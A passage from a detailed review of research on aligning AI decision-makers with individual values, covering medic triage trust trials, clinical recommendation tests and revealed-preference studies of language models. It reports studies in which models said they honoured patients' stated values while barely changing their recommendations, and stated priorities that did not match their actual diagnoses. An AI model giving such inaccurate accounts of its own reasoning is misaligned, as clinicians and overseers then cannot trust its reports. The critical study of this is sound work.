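If Kohane and the models each chose the first patient about half the time, a kappa of 0.17 means they agreed on roughly 59% of pairs, and 0.26 means 63%. The examples helped GPT-4o a little and made the other two models worse. Without examples, agreement on the hard pairs was close to chance. An individual target matters most for these hard decisions, and a dataset with obvious labels leaves them out. Kohane didn't judge the pairs a second time, so there is no measure of his own consistency to compare with the models' agreement.

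The models' explanations also show that the same principle can be used to justify different choices. In one pair, GPT-4o and Claude put a patient with breast cancer ahead of one with Alzheimer's disease, citing the principle of favouring the worst-off. Gemini cited the same principle for the opposite choice, on the grounds that the patient with Alzheimer's was older. The models gave these reasons after making their decisions, so the reasons may not have produced the decisions.

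To measure how well a model responds to alignment, Kohane proposed the Alignment Compliance Index:

ACI = (C_after − C_before) + λ(P_after − P_before)

C is the model's agreement with the clinician, P is its agreement with itself across repeated runs, and λ is the weight given to consistency. Kohane set λ to 1, which means a model can score highly by becoming consistently wrong. When Kohane told GPT-4o to prioritise patients by the healthy years of life they stood to gain, its agreement with the clinician fell from 0.17 to 0.09. But its consistency rose from −0.14 to 1, so the model received an index of 1.07, the highest in the study.

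Kohane also tested what happens when the target changes, using 20 new pairs. The original rule was to see patients with more serious conditions first, and the new rule put anyone with eye pain first. Under the original rule, GPT-4o had the highest compliance index, at 0.31, and Gemini the lowest, at −0.05. Under the new rule, Gemini had the highest, at 0.17, and GPT-4o the lowest, at −0.48. But under both rules, Claude agreed most with the clinician, followed by GPT-4o and then Gemini. With only 20 pairs and three runs per model, some of the reversal in the index could easily be due to chance.

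## Medical triage: tests of trust and delegation with medics

DARPA assumes that medics will delegate decisions more readily to a system that decides as they would. Matching labels in a dataset can't test that, so the In the Moment teams ran trials with people, including military medics. The researchers measured how each participant makes decisions, scored how closely another decision-maker matched them, and asked how much the participant trusted that decision-maker. An early trial found no link between alignment and trust. Later ones found a modest link, but the way researchers scored alignment changed between them.

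### Measuring a medic's attributes

*Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes how the program's early trials worked. A participant follows a combat medic through a series of events and answers probes, which are short questions about what the medic should do next. One probe shows two casualties and offers five courses of action.

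The researchers wrote each probe to bring out a particular attribute. The main trials used two attributes, maximising lives saved and quality of life. Someone high in the first would treat several moderately injured patients before one severely injured patient if more people would survive that way. Someone high in the second favours patients who are likely to function well after treatment.

Each answer gets a score for the attribute. Averaging the scores would lose information, because a medic who alternates between 0 and 1 has the same average as one who always scores 0.5. Cohn and colleagues therefore describe each person with a kernel density estimate:

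f(x) = (1 / nh) Σ_i K((x − x_i) / h)

Here x_i is the score of answer i, n is the number of answers, K is a smooth bump such as a bell curve, and h is the width of the bump. The formula places a bump over every answer and adds the bumps, producing a curve that is high where the person's answers cluster and low where they are rare.

Preliminary analyses suggested that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 probes per person per scenario. That was impractical, so the researchers asked fewer and relied on smoothing to fill the gaps. But smoothing can't recover unobserved choices, and with only a dozen answers, the shape of the curve depends heavily on the smoothing width the researchers choose.

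A small internal test convinced the team that curves made better targets than single numbers. With single numbers, alignment scores bunched between 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1, even for decisions they had written to match the target perfectly. Curves spread the scores out more.

### Turning two distributions into a score

To compare a person's distribution of choices, P, with a system's, Q, the researchers used the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It uses the same entropy H, measured in bits, as the formula for choosing informative questions:

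JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q), where M = ½(P + Q)

Suppose you see a decision and know that it is equally likely to have come from the person or the system. The divergence is how much you learn from the decision, on average, about which of them made it. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if the person and the system never make the same choice.

Suppose Tom picks the option that saves more lives in 80% of probes and a system picks it in 60%, for an average of 70%. The entropies are 0.72 for Tom, 0.97 for the system and 0.88 for the average. The divergence is the average's entropy minus half of each of the other two, or 0.88 − 0.36 − 0.49 = 0.03. Cohn and colleagues don't print their formula for turning the divergence into an alignment score, but subtracting it from 1 gives a score with the right range.

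| How often the system picks the option that saves more lives | Divergence from Tom | 1 − divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 0% | 0.61 | 0.39 |

A system with exactly the opposite leaning to Tom's still scores 0.72, so a score that sounds high may not be.

Tom and the system can disagree about many individual cases even when the score is perfect, because the distributions, like a single score for moral desert, don't show when Tom or the system makes exceptions.

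The smoothing also affects the divergence. Suppose all of one person's answers score 0.4 and all of another's score 0.6. If the bumps are bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.05, the divergence is about 0.91. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the divergence falls to about 0.16, although the answers are the same. Alignment scores from two trials are therefore comparable only if both trials used the same smoothing.

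### The dry run and the next study

The first structured test of the premise was a dry run with 32 people: military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and civilian paramedics. They worked through scenarios as text and in virtual reality, then rated how much they trusted other decision-makers and said whether they would delegate similar decisions to them. These decision-makers were AI systems tuned to 14 to 16 different targets, some using a language model and others a program that looks up similar past cases.

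The researchers didn't tell participants whether a decision-maker was a person or a machine, and they showed no explanations or alignment scores. This separated participants' reactions to the decisions from their general attitudes to AI.

Alignment did not significantly predict trust for either attribute, but the study was small, so this is weak evidence against a link. If each person gave a single rating, a trial with 32 people would detect a true correlation of 0.22 less than a quarter of the time. Several ratings per person improve those odds, but probably not enough to make a null result conclusive. Cohn and colleagues also thought that about 12 probes per attribute were too few, and that participants often lacked the information to apply their own priorities with confidence.

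For the next study, the team cut each scenario to six probes, summarised each patient's visible vital signs with a standard injury score, and showed participants the options a decision-maker had rejected as well as those it had chosen. The team also tried a new way of building distributions from a few answers.

This time, alignment on maximising lives saved predicted both trust and willingness to delegate. Alignment on quality of life was still only weakly or inconsistently related to them. The injury scores may be part of the reason, because they make it easier to see which choice would save more people but are little help in judging how well a survivor will live afterwards. Because the team changed so much at once, the study can't show which change led to the different result.

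### Rescoring the same study

Cohn and colleagues suspected that the scoring caused the weak result on quality of life. Experts had assigned each answer a fixed score for the attribute, and experts can be wrong about what an answer reveals.

The researchers replaced the fixed scores with a method they call calibration. A larger group of people answered both simple trade-off questions and the realistic scenarios. The researchers used their answers to estimate how likely someone at a given level of an attribute is to make each choice. They then inferred a new participant's level from a few choices, much as the flight assistant infers whether Tom is price-minded. If nearly everyone makes the same choice on a probe, we learn little about a person from that choice, even if an expert thinks it strongly expresses the attribute.

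When they recalculated the study's alignment scores this way, alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes.

Calibration is sensible and may well measure attributes better, but Cohn and colleagues developed it after seeing a disappointing result and then tested it on the same data. Researchers in that position can keep revising a score until a link appears, without meaning to mislead anyone. If there were no real link and a team tried five independent scoring methods, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, at least one would produce a significant result 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% of the time. The figure would be lower for methods applied to the same data, because they overlap, and Cohn and colleagues describe only one such revision.

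Even so, the recalculated link for quality of life is best treated as a hypothesis. Testing it would require choosing the scoring method in advance and then collecting ratings from new people. The link for lives saved has stronger support because it appeared before the rescoring.

### The evaluation with 64 military participants

A later evaluation by McVay and colleagues used four attributes: merit focus, favouring one's own unit, personal safety, and searching for more patients. They recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division. Fifty-two were combat medics, and most of the others were nurses, emergency medical technicians or physician assistants. The analysis covered 64 of the 75 participants.

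Each person first answered probes. The researchers then selected the targets that matched the person's attributes most and least closely. The person read decisions by the baseline model and by a model given each target, and rated their trust in each decision-maker.

Trust rose with alignment. The correlation was 0.22 when the targets covered one attribute (189 ratings from 63 people) and 0.23 when they covered several (256 ratings from 64 people), both statistically significant.

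A correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variance in trust ratings. The rest comes from other factors, such as how generously people rate, what else they noticed about the decisions, and chance.

Even the 5% probably overstates how much of people's trust would depend on alignment in ordinary use. The researchers showed people their best and worst matches, so alignment varied more than it would have with random pairing, and a wider range produces a higher correlation. If this selection doubled the standard deviation of the alignment scores, the correlation under random pairing would be about 0.11, which explains little more than 1% of the variance. The design is still a reasonable way to test whether an effect exists.

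### Why 85% is compatible with a weak correlation

Participants also had to choose which of two decision-makers they would rather delegate to. They preferred the aligned model to the baseline model in 85% of these choices. This result is compatible with the correlation of 0.23, although it sounds like a much stronger effect.

A trust rating reflects both a person's view of a decision-maker and how that person tends to use the scale. Suppose Miriam gives the aligned model 5 and the baseline 4, while Tom gives them 3 and 2. Alignment explains only part of the variation in these four ratings, because Miriam rates the baseline higher than Tom rates the aligned model. Yet both prefer the aligned model, so it wins 100% of forced choices. A small advantage can therefore produce a large majority in forced choices if nearly everyone notices it.

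It is harder to tell whether the 85% depends on aligning the model to the individual medic. If most medics would treat the victim of an attack before the attacker, and the baseline model ignores who caused the injuries, then a model aligned to the average medic would also beat the baseline, without any information about the person choosing. This is a serious possibility because McVay and colleagues report that the alignment differences between aligned and baseline models were greater than the variation in people's own attribute scores. If medics resemble one another more than any of them resembles the baseline, a single target for everybody might produce much of the improvement.

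The missing comparison is between a model aligned to the participant and one aligned to the average of the other participants. The average-aligned model would serve the same purpose as the model with pooled training in PRISM-X. The least-aligned model can't serve that purpose because the researchers chose it to differ as much as possible from the participant.

The 85% figure is also the program's target. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* says the second phase aimed to raise the preference for aligned over baseline systems from 60% to 85%. In another post, Kitware describes the same goal as raising the proportion of human decisions that people delegate to AI. These measures differ greatly because someone who always prefers one of two systems may still want to make every decision personally, and a forced choice between the systems doesn't let them say so.

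### Dating the evaluation and the journal paper

McVay and colleagues' slides are undated. The evaluation probably took place after the second phase began in April 2025, because that phase's goals included aligning models to several attributes at once.

*Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems*, published online in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* on October 28, 2025, reports two studies. In one, alignment between decision-makers predicted trust across six attributes in a mass-casualty scenario. The other was more medically realistic and added two kinds of AI system, and alignment again predicted trust and willingness to use the AI.

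The paper strengthens the case for a link because it covers more attributes than Cohn and colleagues' trials. But it comes from the same program, In the Moment, and its second study may overlap with theirs, which also used two kinds of AI system. Not every report from the program therefore counts as an independent replication.

### Do the probes predict what medics do?

Choosing from a list of options is a proxy for treating patients. If the probes measure something real, people's answers should predict how they behave without a list.

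McVay and colleagues checked this in virtual reality, using triage scenes that were less constrained and more realistic than the probes. They report that people's attribute scores predicted the order in which they treated patients, which patients they evacuated, and how they tagged patients by urgency. They also list effects involving proximity and a threat introduced during the scene.

This is the right kind of check, and few of the studies of digital twins or chat ratings have anything like it. But McVay and colleagues name the effects and don't give their sizes. By the formula used earlier for digital twins, a correlation of 0.2 between a medic's score and behaviour would predict which side of an evenly split choice the medic takes 56% of the time, and a correlation of 0.6 would predict it 70% of the time. Either could be statistically significant in a large enough study, but only the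 larger would make the probes very useful for predicting a particular medic's next decision.

British researchers have run a similar trial. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), describes sessions in Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025. Participants worked through desktop and then virtual scenarios. They reviewed decisions by a simulated lead medic who was either aligned or misaligned with them, and learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI. Soldiers from 16 Medical Regiment took part, according to ParaData, an archive of Britain's airborne forces.

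The attributes included merit, affiliation, the number of lives saved and quality of life. The trial could therefore provide the new test needed to check the recalculated quality-of-life result. Dstl's account, published in March 2026, gives no results.

### Do explanations help?

A medic who disagrees with a system might still trust it after hearing its reasons. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues tested this in a pilot with 263 civilians who had no medical training (*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, 2025). They recruited 218 through Reddit and 45 through Amazon's MTurk, a website for paid online tasks.

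Participants made choices in four triage scenarios. They then saw a synthetic decision-maker face a similar dilemma with different details and make either the same kind of choice or the opposite one. For instance, both versions might include a child who would have a better quality of life if treated, but the child's injury would differ. One group saw an explanation of each choice, another could reveal it by clicking a button, and the rest got no explanation.

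Agreement increased trust. In the group with a button, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high when the decision-maker made the same choice as the participant. This would raise a 50% chance of a rating above a given level to 65%. The simple correlation between agreement and trust was 0.15 among the Reddit participants and 0.22 among those from MTurk, so the effect is about as weak among civilians as among medics.

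The evidence on explanations is much weaker. Among participants who saw a decision-maker disagree with them, the odds of higher trust were 0.64 times as high with no explanation as with the button, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.10). Showing the explanation by default made almost no difference compared with the button.

The pilot by Smith and colleagues doesn't show when explanations help. They conclude that explanations helped most when participants already agreed with the decision-maker, but their estimates suggest the opposite. Having no explanation multiplied the odds by about 0.90 when the two agreed and by 0.64 when they disagreed, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

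The result might not apply to medics. People without medical training can judge whether a choice matches their own more easily than whether the reasons for it are medically sound, while a medic could judge both.

### Extending the approach to cyber defence

The second phase extends the program from triage to computer security. The attributes come from three familiar goals: keeping information secret (confidentiality), keeping it accurate and unaltered (integrity), and keeping systems running (availability). These goals often conflict. For example, disconnecting a hospital's server after a suspected break-in may keep patient records secret, but it also prevents doctors from reading them.

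Kitware is testing agents in simulated networks. Some are based on language models, and others are trained by reinforcement learning, in which they learn by trial and error from a reward signal. Kitware's accounts of this work describe the systems and the 85% goal but include no results on whether human defenders trust the agents.

An attribute measured in triage may not be relevant to decisions in cyber defence. A medic's willingness to risk personal safety, for example, has no obvious counterpart for someone working at a keyboard. *From Talk to Triage*, a perspective paper that draws on triage and chatbots, argues that researchers should identify the relevant values separately for each context. DARPA's *In the Moment* has a more ambitious goal, a theory of alignment that predicts decisions and delegation across domains. Success in cyber defence would be good evidence for such a theory if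 the researchers made their predictions in advance. If they had to find new attributes and adjust the scoring again, success would show only that the general method can be made to work in a second domain.

One advantage of cyber defence as a test is that researchers can run the same simulated attack many times and record how much data the attacker steals and how long the systems are down. They could then check whether the agents people trust also perform well.

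### Trust on a screen and delegation in the field

The triage trials measured how people rated decisions they had read, how willing they said they were to delegate, and which of two decision-makers they preferred. None of these responses put a patient at risk or required a medic to give up control of a real patient's care.

Smith and colleagues quote the program's more ambitious aim of building algorithms that can take over decisions with the human "off-the-loop", meaning without human oversight. A medic who gives a system a high trust rating after reading six of its decisions might not let it decide alone during an attack. Conversely, a medic overwhelmed by 40 casualties might delegate to a system they had rated poorly in a quiet room, because otherwise some patients would wait for hours.

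Another limitation is that participants didn't know an AI was involved, whereas medics in the field would. Smith and colleagues cite conflicting evidence on what difference that knowledge makes. Bigman and Gray found in 2018 that people prefer humans to machines for life-and-death decisions, including medical and military ones. Candrian and Scherer found in 2022 that people were more willing to delegate to an AI than to a person, partly because they thought an AI less likely to act in its own interests. A blind trial can't show which reaction would dominate among medics, or whether alignment would still matter once they knew.

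Trust also changes with experience. A medic who works with a system for months will see it make mistakes and may come to trust it less than its alignment score would predict. Cohn and colleagues list long-term studies and field tests as future work. Neither they nor McVay and colleagues report whether patients would do better if medics delegated to aligned systems.

### Is it good to trust a system that agrees with you?

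*DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes the alignment score as a way to establish "appropriate trust". Trust is appropriate when it is higher for systems that deserve it. In the trials, people trusted systems somewhat more when the systems made decisions similar to their own. That extra trust is appropriate only if similar decisions are a good reason to trust a system.

A medic who delegates a question of value may have good reason to want a system that shares the medic's priorities. For example, medics may reasonably disagree about whether an attacker should wait behind a victim whose injuries are equally serious, and no further fact would settle the question.

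But triage decisions also depend on facts, such as which patient is bleeding internally. Suppose Tom chooses between two patients, one choice is medically correct, and he gets it wrong 10% of the time. A second opinion that is also wrong 10% of the time, but independently of him, will agree with him in 82% of cases. When they agree, they are wrong only about 1% of the time, so agreement is strong evidence that he is right. A system that copies Tom's choices perfectly always agrees with him and is still wrong 10% of the time. He would probably find its agreement reassuring, even though it is no evidence that he is right.

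So a system should ideally copy a medic's priorities but not their mistakes. Attributes are better suited to this than a record of past choices, because a target such as "high in maximising lives saved" doesn't specify how to estimate anyone's chance of survival. But a medic who habitually misjudges who can survive may seem to put little weight on saving lives, and the probes could then record that error as a value.

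*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues formally that whether it is rational to delegate to an agent depends on how closely it shares your values, how accurate its beliefs are, and what actions are available to it. A system that can monitor 40 patients at once might be worth using even if its priorities differ a little from the medic's. A perfectly aligned system with poor medical knowledge would be dangerous. The paper concludes that trusting an agent with every kind of problem requires nearly perfect alignment and complete trust in its beliefs.

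Some priorities are questionable even when a medic holds them sincerely. Cohn and colleagues warn that a system aligned to someone with a strong quality-of-life orientation could give patients with severe disabilities lower priority. A system aligned to a medic who favours their own unit would give soldiers from other units lower priority. The medic decides whether to trust the system, but the patients bear the consequences and might prefer a system that follows a common standard. Cohn and colleagues recommend keeping personalisation within the limits of medical doctrine and ethical rules. That would reduce the harm, but it would also limit how closely a system could match an individual medic's preferences.

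Future trials could directly test whether medics' trust is appropriate by planting clear medical errors among an aligned model's decisions, such as sending a patient with a treatable haemorrhage to the back of the queue. If medics trusted that model as much as an aligned model without the errors, alignment would be making them less careful.

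## Clinical recommendations: testing whether stated values change the choice

A doctor who asks a language model for advice can add a sentence about what the patient wants. The reply will usually include a statement that the recommendation takes this into account. One way to check whether it does is to change only the sentence about the patient's wishes and see whether the recommendation changes.

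In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) ran this test on four models, using two cases from notes on patients covered by Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no primary care. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Over 104 trials, Basu gave each model each case once with no stated preferences and once with each of 12 statements, such as "I prefer the safest option even if potential benefit is smaller."

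The models recommended a treatment and rated its aggressiveness from 1 (most conservative) to 5. Basu's value sensitivity index is the change in that rating as a share of the largest change the scale allows:

VSI = |A_value − A_control| / 4

A_value is the rating when the patient states a value, and A_control is the rating when the patient doesn't. Directional concordance is the share of statements that moved the rating in the expected direction. For example, a patient who wants to live as long as possible despite side effects should get a more aggressive recommendation. This measure covers eight of the 12 statements, because Basu didn't expect the other four to affect aggressiveness.

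| Model | Rating with no stated values | Average change in points | Sensitivity index | Directional concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 0.274 | 1.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.177 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 0.156 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.130 | 0.625 |

All four models reported acknowledging the patient's values every time the patient stated any, but their ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. That is 13% to 27% of the 4-point maximum, which matches the index. In the text, Basu describes the shift as 3% to 7% of the maximum. Dividing by 4 a second time gives those lower figures.

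Even the index understates the changes, because a model's starting rating limits how far it can move. A model that starts at 2, for example, can fall by only 1 point or rise by only 3. For any starting rating, the largest possible fall and the largest possible rise add up to 4 points. Four of the eight directional statements call for a higher rating and four for a lower one, so a model that moved as far as possible in the right direction every time would average 2 points, an index of 0.5. On those eight statements, the models' average index ranged from 0.17 for Gemini to 0.30 for DeepSeek, or about a third to three-fifths of that maximum.

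Moving the rating to the end of the scale every time would be poor clinical practice. A patient who says that cost is no concern hasn't asked for the most aggressive treatment. Nobody knows how large each change should be, so its direction is easier to judge. Gemini missed three of the eight directions and Claude missed two, each time because the rating didn't change. Gemini gave the same ratings when the patient cared more about quality of life than about length of life.

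### What the ratings leave out

The perfect acknowledgement rate means little because Basu's prompt told the models to integrate any stated preferences, then asked them to mark true or false for whether they had acknowledged those preferences.

The models also produced the aggressiveness ratings themselves, and no clinician checked them. A model could switch to a cheaper drug for a patient worried about cost and still give the same rating. Each condition was run only once, so the results don't show how much the ratings would vary by chance. There were also only two cases, so a one-point change in one case moves a model's index for that statement by 0.125.

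Without any stated values, GPT-5.2's ratings averaged 1.5 points higher than Claude's or Gemini's. This gap is larger than the average effect of a patient's statement on any of the models. The models may use the scale differently, but if they don't, a clinic's choice of model could matter more than what its patients say they want.

Basu also tested six changes to the prompt, using GPT-5.2 and the chest discomfort case. Having the model score each option against several criteria raised directional concordance from 0.5 to 0.625, which is one more statement out of eight. Having it report its default leanings first produced the same increase. Having it list the patient's values before answering slightly lowered the sensitivity index. None of the six changes had a statistically significant effect. One couldn't have had any effect, because Basu had the model review the ethics of the recommendation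 but never used the review to revise it.

### Fitting a choice model to a language model

A more rigorous test uses the model's choices instead of its ratings. Researchers offer it many pairs of options with different features, record its choices, and use the logit rule to estimate the feature weights that best explain them. They can then compare those weights with the ones the model states and the ones they told it to use. *Unlocking Patient Preferences* describes a similar way to measure what patients want, by asking them to choose between hypothetical treatments.

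Weights are easier to interpret when one of the features is money. Suppose a model's choices between treatments fit this formula:

u = 0.9 × tablet − 0.003 × monthly cost in dollars

Here "tablet" is 1 for a tablet and 0 for an injection. The implied willingness to pay for a tablet is the ratio of the two coefficients, 0.9 / 0.003 = $300 a month. If the tablet costs $300 more than the injection, the two have equal utility and the model picks each half the time. If it costs $200 more, its utility is 0.3 higher than the injection's and the model picks it 57% of the time. Doubling both coefficients would raise that to 65%, because the choices would be less random, but the willingness to pay would still be $300.

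Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, used this method on 240 choices between hotel rooms. With no information about the user, GPT-4o had a coefficient of 3.72 for access to the hotel's club and −3.12 for price. The researchers had put the features on a common scale by dividing each by its standard deviation, so the ratio needs converting back to money. The standard deviation is HK$566 for price and 0.5 for a yes-or-no feature, which gives:

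(3.72 / 0.5) / (3.12 / 566) ≈ HK$1,350 a night

Hotel guests in a 2015 study by Masiero and colleagues valued club access at HK$437. Llama 3.3's willingness to pay for it was HK$1,874, but this fell to HK$864 when Reusens and colleagues removed a phrase about breakfast and evening cocktails. Part of the gap between models and people may therefore come from the wording, and a hotel could influence an assistant's bookings just by describing a feature at greater length.

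Describing the user had extreme effects. When the prompt described a student travelling as cheaply as possible, Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the cheapest room every time. When the prompt described a business traveller whose company was paying for everything, Gemini's implied value for the club rose to HK$92,562 a night. In the 2015 study, leisure guests valued it at HK$411 and business guests at HK$513.

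Gemini's business figure is less absurd than it looks. It makes sense to ignore price when someone else is paying, and the ratio becomes enormous as the price coefficient approaches zero. The student result is more worrying because, as Reusens and colleagues point out, even a traveller on a tight budget may want to pay slightly more for some comfort, or for a flexible booking that could save money later.

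The method also works only when a formula can describe the choices. Reusens and colleagues left out four smaller models whose choices didn't fit well. The problems included always picking the first option and apparently preferring higher prices.

### Stated costs and the costs that diagnoses imply

A diagnosis depends on how likely the disease is as well as on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A model that rules out a disease might think the disease unlikely, or it might put little weight on missing it. To separate the two, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked models for the probability of disease in one conversation and for a decision in another. The model could diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. If p is the probability of disease, the expected costs are:

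- diagnose: (1 − p) × c_FP
- rule out: p × c_FN
- defer: c_defer

Here c_FP is the cost of a false positive (diagnosing a disease the patient doesn't have), c_FN is the cost of a false negative (missing one the patient has), and c_defer is the cost of putting off the decision.

Suppose p is 0.2, a false positive costs 1, a false negative costs 5 and deferring costs 0.5. The expected cost is then 0.8 for diagnosing, 1.0 for ruling out and 0.5 for deferring, so the model should defer. If a false negative costs only 2, ruling out has an expected cost of 0.4 and becomes the best choice. Given enough decisions and probabilities, the researchers could use the logit rule to find the relative costs that best explained a model's behaviour.

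The researchers studied four diagnoses: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in infants. The heart disease and diabetes cases came from patient datasets, and the other two sets came from probability models that clinicians specified. They also asked each model to state the relative costs directly. The table shows how often a model's decisions matched the lowest-cost choice, given its own probability estimates.

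| Model | Using the costs it stated | Using costs fitted to its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% |

So a doctor who asked one of these models about its priorities would get a poor guide to its diagnoses. The models' stated priorities often put more weight on avoiding false negatives, relative to false positives, than their diagnoses did. Asking about a specific patient instead of the disease in general didn't reliably help.

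The comparison favours the fitted costs, because the researchers estimated them from the same decisions the costs were used to explain. Some models also deferred almost every time on some tasks, and costs that always imply deferring will match those decisions without revealing much about trade-offs. The wording probably contributed to the gap too, because the researchers asked what the costs should be rather than which costs the model uses. They also counted a model as deferring if it answered "No" when asked whether it could make a decision, but that answer could reflect a lack of confidence rather than a preference for waiting.

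### Telling the model which costs to use

Yamin and colleagues then put target costs in the prompt and estimated the models' costs again. The fitted costs usually moved in the right direction, but many fell short of the target or overshot it, and some moved the wrong way. They landed near the target most often for GPT-5 with high reasoning and moved the wrong way most often for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers chose the targets, so the test doesn't show how well the models would follow a real patient's priorities.

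To see why the instructions didn't work better, the researchers predicted how much each one should improve a model's decisions. The predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvement when they assumed the model fully adopted the target costs, and 0.91 when they used costs fitted to the model's decisions after the instruction. This suggests that the models were mostly following the wrong costs rather than choosing at random. But the researchers estimated the fitted costs from the same decisions they used to measure the improvement, so some of the stronger correlation is unsurprising.

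Adding a probability to the prompt also changed the models' apparent priorities. When the prompt included a model's own earlier estimate, the model deferred less often, and its decisions matched its newly fitted costs 85% to 100% of the time. The estimate should have added no new information, yet the model acted as if the cost of deferring had risen. A doctor who adds a risk figure to a prompt could therefore unintentionally change how the model trades off different mistakes.

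One way to avoid this is to have the model estimate the probability and let ordinary code apply the patient's costs, much as Adams and colleagues' code chose the triage option closest to a target. The recommendation would then follow the stated costs exactly, but it would still depend on the quality of the probability estimate and the costs.

### Separating preferences from decision errors

Yamin and colleagues' formula puts everything that the costs don't explain into one random term. A model might have the right priorities and still slip occasionally or fail to think ahead. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimated preferences and several kinds of error together. For a single choice among n options, their rule is:

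P(i) = (1 − ε) exp(βu_i) / Σ_j exp(βu_j) + ε / n

β is how closely the choices follow the utilities, and ε is the chance of a lapse, in which the model picks an option at random. Suppose a model strongly prefers A to B but lapses 10% of the time. It will pick A in 95% of choices, because half of its lapses also land on A. The plain logit rule would treat those choices as a utility gap of 2.9, and so would mistake a very strong preference for a weaker one.

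For decisions over several rounds, the full version adds terms for giving less weight to later rounds, looking only one round ahead, and tending to repeat or avoid the previous action.

The researchers tested three models with 27 to 31 billion parameters on games with a scripted partner. Choices affected the model's own payoff, the partner's payoff, the inequality between those payoffs and an environmental outcome. With no instructions about what to value, the models gave the partner's payoff about as much weight as their own in standard one-off choice tasks, but almost no weight in the games. So preferences measured in simple, separate choices may not predict what a model does when several goals conflict.

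The researchers also gave the models 24 profiles describing what to value. The preferences inferred from the models' choices in the games broadly matched the profiles, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92, but missed finer differences. Profiles that called for a weight of one-third on money produced an average weight of 0.47, and those that called for one-half produced 0.48. Models had similar trouble with moderate risk tolerance in Mainali and colleagues' insurance test. The same profile could also work well in one game and poorly in another. Telling a model to care only about the environment led to an average environmental weight of 0.99 in a game about preventing a shared loss, but 0.42 in one about using a shared resource.

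Decision errors don't fully explain these mismatches. When the researchers fixed the preferences at the instructed values and estimated only the errors, they predicted new choices less accurately than when they estimated both. The models therefore seem to have had somewhat different priorities from those in their instructions. But as Abels and colleagues acknowledge, different combinations of preferences and errors can explain the same choices. A model that contributes little to a shared fund may give little weight to its partner's interests, or it may have failed to account for later rounds. The researchers also used only one wording for each profile, so another might have worked better.

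### Measuring agreement when the user is indifferent

Some apparent disagreements don't matter, because the user has no preference between the options. Karnysheva, Drescher and Klakow (2025), in *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs*, give the example of a user deciding what to take out in the rain. An umbrella and a raincoat are equally good, a jacket is worse, and a laptop and keys are equally useless. Of the ten pairs of objects, the user strictly prefers one object in eight and is indifferent in two.

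The researchers use two measures of agreement. Strict preference overlap is the share of the user's strict preferences that the model shares. Kendall distance with penalty counts disagreements:

K = D + p × W

D is the number of pairs that the model and the user rank in opposite orders. W is the number of pairs where only the model or only the user is indifferent, and p is the weight given to each of those pairs, here 0.5.

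Suppose one assistant treats the umbrella and raincoat as equally good and everything else as equally bad. It misses two of the user's eight strict preferences, jacket over laptop and jacket over keys, so its overlap is 6/8 = 0.75 and its distance is 0.5 × 2 = 1. Another assistant ranks the raincoat first, then the umbrella, jacket, laptop and keys. It gets all eight strict preferences right, for an overlap of 1, but adds two that the user doesn't have, so its distance is also 1. Overlap is enough if the assistant only has to avoid picking something worse. Distance is more useful if unnecessary distinctions are a nuisance, for example if they lead the assistant to remind the user to pack a raincoat when the user already has an umbrella.

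The two measures also favoured different methods in a test with 40 objects, 23 situations and one invented user. One method gave each object a point for every pairwise win and half a point for every tie. Its overlap was 0.85 when used with GPT-4. But across the three models tested, it divided the objects into an average of about 21 levels of preference, while the user had fewer than four. Another method grouped objects when the model's preferences formed a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. It had the best distance for all three models, but its overlap was 0.14 when used with GPT-4, because it put the objects into about two large groups. The models date from 2023, but the measurement problem applies to newer ones too.

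Indifference can also affect the comparison between stated and revealed preferences. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tests models both when they must pick one of two values and when they may also answer "equal preference" or "depends". It excludes these neutral answers from the rankings, so if a model usually answers "depends", its ranking is based on the few comparisons where it picked a value.

### Predicting kidney-transplant choices

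The kidney choices earlier were about which of two patients should receive an organ. A patient who needs a transplant instead chooses between accepting one kidney and waiting for a better one. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, a May 2026 conference abstract by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, tested whether GPT-4 could predict such choices from a few earlier ones by the same patient. The options differed in the time until the transplant and the years of regular and low kidney function.

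The researchers simulated the 605 patients. They fitted real patients' answers with a mixed logit model, a version of the logit rule in which the weights vary from person to person, and drew each simulated patient's weights from the estimated range. GPT-4 predicted one choice per patient and was right 75.5% of the time after seeing one other choice, 78.2% after three and 80.0% after five.

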